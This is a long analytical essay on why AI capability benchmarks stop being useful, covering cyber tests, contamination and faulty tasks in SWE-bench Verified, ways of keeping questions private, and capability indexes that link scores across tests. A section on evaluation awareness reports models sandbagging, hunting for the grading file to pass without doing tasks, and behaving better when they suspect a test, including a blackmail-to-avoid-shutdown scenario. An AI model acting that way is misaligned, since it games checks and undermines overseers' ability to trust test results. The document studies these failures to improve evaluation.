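This caution mostly burdens legitimate users, because network defenders use many of the same techniques as attackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that automated monitors send suspicious requests to a less capable model. The company expects this to affect a very small portion of traffic. People who often use the riskier functions have to verify their identity. Anthropic likewise accepts that its filters on Claude Fable 5.1, the general-access version of Mythos 5.1, will block some harmless requests. These burdens seem modest compared with the harm from a severe attack, so the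 rule is a good one as long as developers keep the restrictions narrow.

It still doesn't remove the need for a new test. Old tests can still clear weak models that fail them, but a developer whose best model passes everything can't tell how far past the threshold the model is. That distance affects how strong the safeguards need to be and whether the developer could safely relax them. The developer also can't tell whether the model has reached the next threshold. OpenAI had this problem in August, when it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra.

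In September, OpenAI went further and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, as OODA Loop reports. The Zero Energy results support that conclusion, because one way to meet the threshold is to plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The harder test helped OpenAI move from a precaution to a finding. Critical is OpenAI's top level, so an even harder test can't trigger a higher one. It could still help OpenAI judge its safeguards and help AISI assess other developers' models, which AISI plans to run on Zero Energy.

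### Harder tests, or attacks in the real world

Some people in the industry doubt that fixed tests can keep up. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that the company considered them "useless" by the end of 2025. He thinks current tests cover only the most basic skills and come nowhere near measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

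The obvious alternative is to watch how attackers use models. Real attacks involve the defenders, distractions and luck that a simulation leaves out. Studying them would also show whether high test scores lead to harm, which no test can establish on its own. AISI said in April that it would start tracking AI-assisted campaigns against real systems, as well as building better-defended ranges.

But attacks are a late signal. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, yet in late September Martin reported that nobody had observed a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). A developer that had waited for this evidence before adding safeguards would have added them months too late.

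The attacks also provide little evidence about the strongest models. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to hacking software that people combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and says that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Developers restrict who can use their most capable models for hacking, so a low number of attacks with those models may only mean that the restrictions work. Developers also can't observe real-world use of a model they haven't released.

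Developers therefore still need tests before release, and reports of real attacks are better for checking afterwards whether the tests measured the right things. Evaluators could make their tests last longer by including tasks well beyond current models, giving partial credit, and recording cost and time. They should also start building the next test before models solve the current one. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, so an evaluator that waits until then will spend months without a test that can measure the best models.

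AISI has also tried a test that falls between a simulation and real use. Over two weeks, it had several frontier models search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. The models found real problems, which AISI's staff fixed. Other organisations could do the same to learn useful things about their own defences. But the exercise can be used to compare models only once, because every repair changes the test. To find out whether next year's models are better, AISI would have to keep an unrepaired copy and test them on it.

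## SWE-bench Verified: a test spoiled by leaked answers and faulty items

Most of the cyber tests stopped being useful because models got better at hacking. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, became unreliable because some of its answers were in models' training data and its automatic marking rejected correct solutions to some tasks.

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Its tasks are real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the description that someone posted at the time and a copy of the code from before the fix, and has to write the fix itself. The result must then pass two sets of hidden checks. The old code fails the first set, which tests whether the model has solved the problem. The old code passes the second set, which tests whether the fix has broken anything else.

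SWE-bench was one of several tests OpenAI used for the Medium level of "model autonomy" in an earlier version of its Preparedness Framework. The current version no longer has that level. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some tasks were hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to skill, so the test understated what models could do. In a dangerous capability test, understating a model's ability is a worse error than overstating it.

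To fix this, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair checks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remainder became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score with the best publicly available scaffold rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on the new one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

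### The 2026 audit

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and advised other developers to do the same. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were holding it back. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

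| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The checks insist on one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| The checks test for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the checks call a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions. A correct solution fails if it gives the function any other name. In another, the original fix dealt with three bugs, so the checks cover all three, but the task describes only one.

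The audit started from tasks that a strong model kept failing. This is an efficient way to find checks that reject good solutions, but it was unlikely to find checks that accept bad ones, because models would usually pass those tasks. Anthropic's follow-up to its staff survey was similarly one-sided.

OpenAI first noticed signs of a leak in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The checks for one task require a new setting called edit_only that the description doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the setting from a later version of the software.

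OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task over 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 could see the answers, so in the most serious cases another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number.

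This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how many tasks each had memorised or how many points that added, and OpenAI estimates neither. Some of what the models learned is real skill, since reading a project's code makes a model better at working on it. But people took the score as a sign of how well a model would handle unfamiliar code, such as a company's private software.

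### How the two faults hide each other

Faulty tasks lower the highest score a model can reach without leaked answers, so a test can stop measuring improvement well below 100%. Leaked tasks raise a model's score without improving its ability. When a test has both faults, the errors can offset each other, so the score can look about right.

Suppose that 25 of 500 tasks (5%) are unsolvable and a model has memorised the answers to 50 others (10%). The remaining 425 are sound and new to the model, and it solves a share p of them. Its score is then (50 + 425p) / 500.

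| True ability (p) | Score with faulty tasks only | Score with leaked tasks only | Score with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 37.0% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 73.0% | 69.5% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% |

The model with a true ability of 70% scores 69.5%, so nobody would suspect a problem from its score. Fixing only one of the faults makes the score less accurate. If the evaluator removes the 25 unsolvable tasks but misses the leak, the score rises to 73.2%. The faults also shrink the differences between models, because a gain of 10 points in true ability adds only 8.5 points to the score.

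Some tasks in SWE-bench Verified have both faults, and a model that remembers the original fix can pass them because it also remembers the function name that the checks require. If all 25 unsolvable tasks in the example were among the 50 memorised ones, the same model would score 73% and could in principle reach 100%, while a better model that had never seen the answers could score at most 95%.

The faults OpenAI found are larger than those in the example. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the test, so if nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, the true ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score in February was less than three points below that. An evaluator who waited for scores near 100% before looking for a harder test would have started too late.

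Scores then rose above the supposed ceiling. Vals AI, a company that runs independent tests, reported in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the model scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified in June. That is 475 of 500 tasks, including at least 57 that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty. Fable 5 may have solved some of these without having memorised the fixes, since OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a strong model may sometimes guess a function name from a project's naming conventions. But the last dozen points on this test are a very poor measure of programming skill.

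OpenAI was therefore right to retire the test rather than repair it. It could have deleted the 82 tasks, but models had probably seen many of the other 418 as well. Some evaluators still run the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels it "Flawed", uses 484 of the 500 tasks, and notes that Epoch substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. These details let readers see that Epoch's scores from before and after that month do not belong on one trend line, and that they are not directly comparable with Vals AI's.

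### The replacement had the same fault

When OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's probes had also found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

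A "broken" task here may reject correct fixes or accept incorrect ones. Software agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 broken tasks, and engineers who reviewed the same suspect tasks counted 249. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, at least 56 of them broken even by the lower count. One reason is that some checks let incomplete fixes through. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more often than any other. A model's score could therefore be too high or too low, and no simple adjustment to the ceiling would correct it.

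OpenAI should have audited SWE-bench Pro before recommending it, particularly since its tasks came from the same kind of source as those in SWE-bench Verified. Programmers write checks for a particular fix, and they can settle anything unclear by talking to each other. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. This is slower, but it also partly solves the problem of leaked answers, because no public fix exists for a model to have read.

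### Finding faulty questions from the pattern of answers

Expert review of every question is too expensive for most tests, so evaluators need a way to choose which questions to check. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from psychometrics. If a test measures a single ability, models that do well overall should be more likely to get each question right, so a question on which better models do worse may be faulty.

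If five strong models and five weak ones take a test, four of the strong models and two of the weak ones might answer a sound question correctly. On another question, the answer is seven dollars, but the marking program accepts "$7" and rejects "$7.00". If the strong models tend to copy the price format used in the question, perhaps one of them passes, along with four of the weak models. This question then correlates negatively with the rest of the test. The dollar question is real and comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

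Truong and colleagues calculated each question's average correlation with all the others in nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. Experts then reviewed the 50 questions per benchmark that this method flagged as most suspicious. In the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. One question in a safety benchmark used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that mistakenly wrote about actual birds got better marks. In a Thai exam, a scanning error had turned a seven into a three, which left no correct option.

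Faulty questions can greatly change a model's rank. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from bottom before a team corrected the questions, and second from top afterwards.

The method can't detect a task whose checks nobody can satisfy, because a question that every model fails has no correlation with anything. A negative correlation doesn't prove a fault either, because a question may draw on a different skill from the others, or, in a virology test, stronger models might refuse more often. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten developers, but few dangerous capability tests have close to that many. OpenAI's approach complements this method because it starts from the tasks that a strong model repeatedly fails, and so needs only one model.

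### Keeping questions out of training data

Test writers can put a canary, a unique string of characters, in every file so that developers can search their training data for it and delete any document that contains it. This works only if developers filter for the string and people who copy the questions also copy the string. A canary could not have protected SWE-bench, because the original fixes were already public without one.

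Another protection is to keep writing new questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, gives the example of LiveBench, which draws on recent sources. A model can't have trained on a question that didn't exist when its training ended. But the evaluator then has to link each new batch to the last, as licensing boards do.

Evaluators can also keep their questions private. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company runs on new models, does this for all its benchmarks. Using a private question still exposes it to some extent, because most leading models run on their developers' servers, so the evaluator has to send the developer the question.

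The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI, has an unusually detailed policy on leaks. It publishes some puzzles, sends a "semi-private" set to developers' servers, and lets only a few trusted parties use a third set. Developers must keep no record of the semi-private puzzles. The foundation still expects some leakage, so it releases a new version of the test about once a year. It also watches the gap between scores on the public and semi-private puzzles, because a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private ones are leaking.

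Private questions don't stop a developer from training on similar ones. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, up from a previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the puzzle format became public. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, another private set of puzzle games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that this didn't rule out a broad improvement in reasoning, and the Witness author later agreed there had been some. Either way, keeping the questions private did not make the test last, as ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95% in early September.

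### When secrecy costs coverage

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 on the condition that it could keep all users' prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because that would have left its private puzzles on Anthropic's servers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

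Readers could not compare Fable 5, one of the strongest public models, with its rivals on ARC Prize's test for some time after its release. ARC Prize now lists it at 98.5% and 89.2% on the first two versions of the test, but still has no score for the third. Fable 5.2, from November, has scores on all three.

ARC Prize had a reasonable case. Its policy would mean little if it made an exception for a large developer, and it had no way to check what happened to the puzzles during those 30 days. Following the policy also did little harm, because no safety decision depended on the result.

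An evaluator of dangerous capabilities should weigh the risk of a leak differently. Fresh questions can correct the error if a leak inflates later models' scores, but if the evaluator refuses to test a model, nobody outside the company may know what it can do. Instead of refusing, the evaluator could use part of its private questions on the model, treat those as public from then on, and keep the rest for models offered on better terms. This requires a pool large enough to split, and most dangerous capability tests are small.

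### Models that notice the test

A model can also recognise that it is being tested without having seen any of the questions, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. This causes the most trouble in tests of behaviour, such as whether a model will blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. It also affects capability tests, where O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that models may sandbag, or underperform on purpose.

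A model can also score higher because it recognizes that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models searching during a test for the file that contains the grading program. A model that finds this file can pass without doing the task. So a high score from a model that knows it is being tested is good evidence of ability only if the evaluator has checked how the model got that score.

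Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also reports experiments on whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. A model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they increased it. This is much stronger evidence than a model's passing remark about a test, which might have no effect on what it does.

Anthropic left the full results of three extreme scenarios, including the blackmail one, out of its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative.

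A model's remarks are an incomplete measure of its awareness that it may be in a test. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. According to an online summary of the system card, also called *Evaluation Awareness*, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Two months later, in the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again described rates of awareness as significant and said the model did not always put this awareness into words. Anthropic found that spoken awareness was significantly higher in Claude Sonnet 5, released at the end of June, than in earlier models.

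Hobbhahn gives rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. These figures don't form a trend line, because different tests and ways of counting can produce very different rates. For this reason, Ulurmak and Kurban say that claims about awareness need stated conditions and denominators.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly change an evaluation's result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 29% of the tests, the evaluator sees misbehaviour in 7.1% of runs. If a later model with the same tendencies recognises 95%, the evaluator sees misbehaviour in only 0.5%, and the later model appears much safer.

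Evaluators could guard against this by reporting results separately for runs in which the model seemed to recognize the test. But models' written output doesn't always show this recognition, so sorting the runs properly requires measuring internal activity, as Anthropic did. Outside evaluators rarely have the access to do that.

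## Capability indexes: keeping one scale while the tests underneath change

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and each replacement usually starts a new scale. A capability index is meant to keep one scale in use as benchmarks are replaced. It combines results from many benchmarks, so people can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which had nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch. The launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, advertised it as "saturation-proof".

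A plain average of benchmark scores wouldn't keep the scale constant when the benchmarks change. Federiakin (2025) points out in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that averaging assumes every question is equally hard. If Epoch replaced an easy benchmark with a hard one, every model's average would fall even though no model had changed.

### How the index works

The index uses the item response formula from the opening section, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

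expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Model's capability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
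|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models that score between 140 and 150 on the index very well, but it is nearly useless above 160. WeirdML is less sensitive but works over a wider range.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores it has collected. It doesn't need every model's score on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. An old model run only on easy benchmarks can be compared with a new one run only on hard benchmarks, as long as other models have been run on both kinds.

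The scores alone don't determine where the scale starts or how large its unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged. So does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes. Ho and colleagues settled this by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch now fixes two models instead, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

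ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

In the founding paper, these two models had raw capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one raw unit equals about 24 index points. The paper found that the best models were improving by 0.55 raw units a year, or about 13 points. Epoch AI later measured 14 points a year on the index itself, using data up to September 2026.

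The two fixed models have no margin of error because Epoch AI defines their scores. Every other model's margin of error applies to its distance from those two. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that an index value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values.

### When a benchmark saturates, leaves or joins

Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on everything would have no index score. So the index avoids saturation only as long as people keep writing benchmarks that the best models fail.

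A saturated benchmark is worth keeping in an index because it can separate weaker models. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested this with a similar index by ranking the same models on either ten selected benchmarks or a much larger pool, then checking how well each ranking predicted results on benchmarks they had held back. In their stricter comparison, the larger pool raised the average correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. A developer can therefore stop using a test in its decisions and still leave it in an index.

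Removing benchmarks seems to have little effect on the overall trend. Ho and colleagues ran their analysis 100 times, dropping a random selection of benchmarks each time, and estimated yearly progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 raw units in 95% of the runs. The effect would be larger if Epoch lost the few benchmarks that connect old models to new ones.

Most models score close to zero on a new, hard benchmark, which leaves little evidence of how hard it is. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty in such cases. The estimate changes when later models do better, which can move the scores of models that took the benchmark earlier. A new benchmark can also give one skill too much weight if it resembles an old one. When Lin and Lin added four copies of existing benchmarks to their pool, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. Giving similar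 benchmarks less weight reduced the average to 0.63 places.

Epoch estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't. ProPakistani (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had 161 points and GPT-5.5 Pro had 160. In Epoch's data from 1 September, they had 162.5 and 161.7. Both scores had risen by a point or more, but the gap was about the same. It is therefore safer to compare models within one release of the index than across releases.

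Gaps between models can also change. In the September data, Gemini 3 Pro was 3.1 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI's later page, *Claude Opus 4.5*, shows a lead of one point, 153 to 152. At 14 points a year, that two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress. The change may come from new data or from Epoch's switch during the autumn from a least-squares fit to a Bayesian one.

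The definition of a fixed point has also changed. At launch, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigned a score of 150 to GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. Aigazine reports that Epoch later began to use each model's best result across all settings. Suppose GPT-5's best result is two points above its result at the medium setting. Assigning 150 to the best result instead would shrink the scale, and a model that previously scored 160 would drop to 157.3.

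Epoch tells readers that scores may shift, and it publishes its code and data, so this is far from silent recalibration. But a reader who saved scores in two different months can't convert one set to the other's scale. Epoch could help by numbering its releases and, whenever it changes the method, publishing the old method's results on the same data.

### Linking two tests, step by step

Epoch links dozens of benchmarks at once, but two are enough to show how linking works. Suppose a developer replaces a virology test that has a cut score of 60% with a harder one. Models A, B and C have taken both tests, so they can serve as anchors. Model D came out after the change and has taken only the new test. The developer wants to know whether D would have reached 60% on the old test.

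Percentages bunch together near 0 and 100, so the developer first converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Model | Old test | New test | Old, log-odds | New, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 12% | −1 | −2 |
| B | 50% | 27% | 0 | −1 |
| C | 73% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| D | not taken | 38% | ? | −0.5 |

The three anchors lie on a straight line:

new = old − 1

D's result of −0.5 on the new test therefore corresponds to 0.5 on the old one, which converts back to 62%. D is over the cut score, so the developer should add safeguards.

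Now suppose that C had trained on questions from the new test and scored 73% on it instead of 50%. Its log-odds on the new test are now 1 instead of 0, and the best line through the three anchors becomes:

new = 1.5 × old − 0.67

D's −0.5 now corresponds to 0.11 on the old test, or 53%. The developer would conclude that D is below the cut score and release it with ordinary protections, although D has not changed. So when an anchor model has seen the answers, other models can look safer than they are.

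With only three anchors, the developer would struggle to identify the faulty one. B lies furthest from the faulty line, although C caused the error. Leaving out one anchor at a time puts D at 56% without A, 50% without B and 62% without C. These results show that the link is unstable, but not which anchor to distrust. With ten anchors, C would stand out, as the leaked question did in the licensing exam.

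Even the clean calculation only links the two tests; it doesn't equate them. Equated scores are interchangeable, which requires the tests to measure the same skill with similar precision. The developer can say that D would probably have scored about 62% on the old test, but this is a prediction with its own margin of error.

### What makes links fail

In practice, links between AI tests often have too few anchor models. Costa linked METR's two task suites using seven models, but needed about 31 to detect a 10% error in the slope. He linked MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to its successor MMLU-Pro using six models, but needed about 23.

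Those figures are based on the current spread of the anchors' scores. Three models that score 48%, 50% and 52% on the old test give a poor estimate of the slope, because small random errors in their scores can tilt the fitted line. If the scores of the anchors for METR's suites were spread twice as widely, with the same noise, about ten anchors would estimate the slope as precisely as 31 at the current spread. Choosing anchors with scores further apart is therefore often better than adding more anchors.

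A new version of a test may also measure something different. MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options from MMLU, and it demands more reasoning. When Costa compared the two, whether MMLU-Pro appeared to spread models more widely depended on how the scores were transformed. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, which suggests about the same spread as MMLU, but 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the scores, which suggests a wider one.

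No transformation of scores can correct for a change in the skill being tested. Suppose a developer replaces a test of facts about viruses with one on laboratory troubleshooting. A model that reasons well but knows few facts could do well on the new test, and its converted score would then overstate its knowledge. More anchors would show that models were scattered around the line linking the two tests' scores, but the tests would still measure different skills.

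### Choosing the anchors in advance

Evaluators mostly link tests through whichever models happen to have taken both. Costa recommends designing a panel of anchors instead, with models or questions from across the old score range and from several model families. He also recommends allowing for errors in both the old scores and the new ones. For a dangerous capability test, an evaluator could do it like this:

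1. Before writing the new test, choose about ten models from several developers, spaced from near the bottom of the old test's range to near the top.
2. Include as many open-weight models as possible. Anyone can keep a copy of their files, so no developer can withdraw them.
3. Use only models that finished training before anyone wrote the new questions, so that none can have seen the answers.
4. Run every model on both tests with the same tools, token budget and marking program, and with refusals removed.
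5. Fit the line to eight of the models and use it to predict the other two. If the predictions miss by more than a margin set beforehand, report the new test on a separate scale.

This would have prevented the error with model C, and it takes much less work than building a new test. It is harder to do at the top of the range. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so the strongest anchors will be closed models, which their developers can switch off. The next model may also be stronger than every anchor, in which case the evaluator will have to extend the line past the data. Evaluators also aren't building up the records they would need. In Costa's sample of 62 models, none of the 35 open-weight ones had a METR time horizon.

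### Why Anthropic's scores and Epoch's can't be subtracted

Anthropic uses its own version of the index to judge whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public collection. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. Anthropic revised the names in the card a day after publishing it because they were confusing.

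In September Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 161.98, based on 46 benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 158.20 to 169.00. In November Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on its own index. The two scores are on different scales, so the 12-point difference between them doesn't measure progress. If they were on the same scale, it would represent about ten months of normal progress in ten weeks, which would be alarming.

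Models that appear on both indexes show why they can't be treated as one. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model with different safeguards:

| Model | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index, 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 | 161.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | 159.5 | 162.5 |

Anthropic's index puts Mythos 5 slightly below Opus 5, while Epoch's puts Fable 5 slightly above Opus 5, so adding a fixed number to one column of the table can't reproduce the other. These differences are well within the margins of error, and Fable 5's safeguards may have affected its results, so the table isn't evidence that either index is wrong. But it does show that converting between the indexes would require scores for far more than two models.

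The simplest solution is to score both models in a single fit of one index. Anthropic could publish such scores for Mythos 5.1 and its successor, or Epoch could do so for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Otherwise, to allow conversion between the two indexes, Anthropic would have to publish its scores for many older models that Epoch has also rated, from weak to strong, with the date of each fit. It would also have to disclose which benchmarks it used and how the errors in different models' scores are related. Outsiders have tried to convert scores without this information. A reader's comment on Benjamin Todd's newsletter describes a chart by Ramez Naam that converts Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale. Such a conversion is fitted to models scored on both indexes. If its slope were wrong by 10%, a model 22 points above the middle of that group would be off by 2.2 points, or about eight weeks of progress.

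Trends within Anthropic's index avoid the conversion problem but still depend on the analyst's choices. *Overview*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that progress accelerated by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date chosen as the start of the acceleration.

### What an index can say about danger

Evaluators may want to use an index in place of a dangerous capability test that has saturated. The best evidence for doing so is that general capability predicts a great deal. Ho and colleagues found that models' index scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

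If a virology test were part of the index, its cut score would correspond to a score on the index. For example, if the test had a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.08, a model would be expected to reach a cut score of 60% at a capability of about 150. Years after the test had saturated, an index score of 165 would still suggest that a new model was well past the cut.

A particular model can be much better at virology than its index score suggests. Near this cut score, one index point corresponds to about two percentage points on the test. A model that beats its expected test score by ten percentage points would therefore reach 60% at an index score of about 145 instead of 150, so a score of 146 could not rule out the capability. That five-point gap represents more than four months of progress.

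Such differences between models are common and follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained mainly to design proteins might score very low even if it could help build a weapon.

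Cybersecurity provides the strongest evidence against relying on a general index. *Domain-specific ECI* reports that Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to make a separate Cyber ECI. When Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, it found that Mythos Preview was a major advance at turning software flaws into working attacks. An early version of that model has a score on the cyber index but none on the general one.

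Domain indexes can't show whether a dangerous skill is growing faster than general ability over the long term, because Epoch rescales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If all models' hacking skills had improved twice as fast as their general ability for three years, the rescaling would hide it. Domain indexes can still reveal a sudden jump, or show that one company's models have become unusually good at hacking.

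An index also has no built-in danger threshold. Epoch AI explains that the difficulty ratings in its index reflect how hard tasks are for AI models on average, not how hard they are for people. Trials with novices would be needed to find the index value at which they begin to succeed with a model's help, and that value might differ between model families.

Faults in the benchmarks also carry over to the index. SWE-bench Verified, which has leaked answers and broken tasks, was one of five benchmarks that Epoch ran itself for the founding paper. Ho and colleagues checked whether models scored higher on benchmarks that leading developers advertise than on ones they don't. The difference was 0.12 raw units, or about eleven weeks of progress, and could easily have been due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate tuning, but the comparison would miss leaks that affected both groups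 of benchmarks equally.

An index is more useful for deciding when to run other tests. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulated histories without an acceleration. That rate would be far too high for concluding that a model is dangerous, but it is tolerable if an alarm only leads a developer to run its hazard tests sooner. A developer could commit to running the full set of hazard tests whenever a model scores five points above the last model that was fully tested. It should still test specialised models whatever their index score, and it should never clear a model on the basis of a low score alone.

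## Proposed rules for retiring a benchmark, tried on the cases

A capability index can help a developer decide when to run its danger tests, but not when to stop relying on one. In the cases so far, each developer or evaluator decided when to stop in its own way. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes general rules for this decision. The paper defines full deprecation as no longer using a benchmark to evaluate current or future models, and partial deprecation as updating the benchmark and keeping the parts that still work.

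They argue that bad benchmarks survive because few people gain from retiring them. A company doesn't want to drop a test that its model leads, and the people who built the test want to protect their reputations. A new benchmark also breaks the continuity of the leaderboard.

### Seven reasons to retire a benchmark

| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Top scores are near the ceiling, so further gains reveal little | No general rule |
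| Contamination | Models have memorised leaked questions | Partial: remove leaked questions or vary their details |
| Statistical bias | Unbalanced answers let models score well without the skill | Partial: rebalance the questions |
| Annotation errors | Labels or answer keys are wrong | Partial if the errors are few, full if they are many |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it | Usually full |
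| Invalidated assumptions | A simplification behind the test no longer holds | Usually full |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed | No general rule |

San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no numerical limits. They compare the criteria to case law, in which precedents gradually settle what counts. That is reasonable for a first proposal, but it lets a developer call a score of 85% saturation on an inconvenient test but not on a useful one.

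The criteria also don't distinguish faults that lower scores from faults that raise them, which matters in a danger test. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an analysis of MMLU, a general knowledge test, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. If half of those errors were wrong answer keys, a virologist who knew everything would score only about 72%, and safeguards set to trigger at 75% would never do so. Leaks usually raise scores, so an evaluator with a limited budget should check the answer keys first.

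### Who decides, and what they publish

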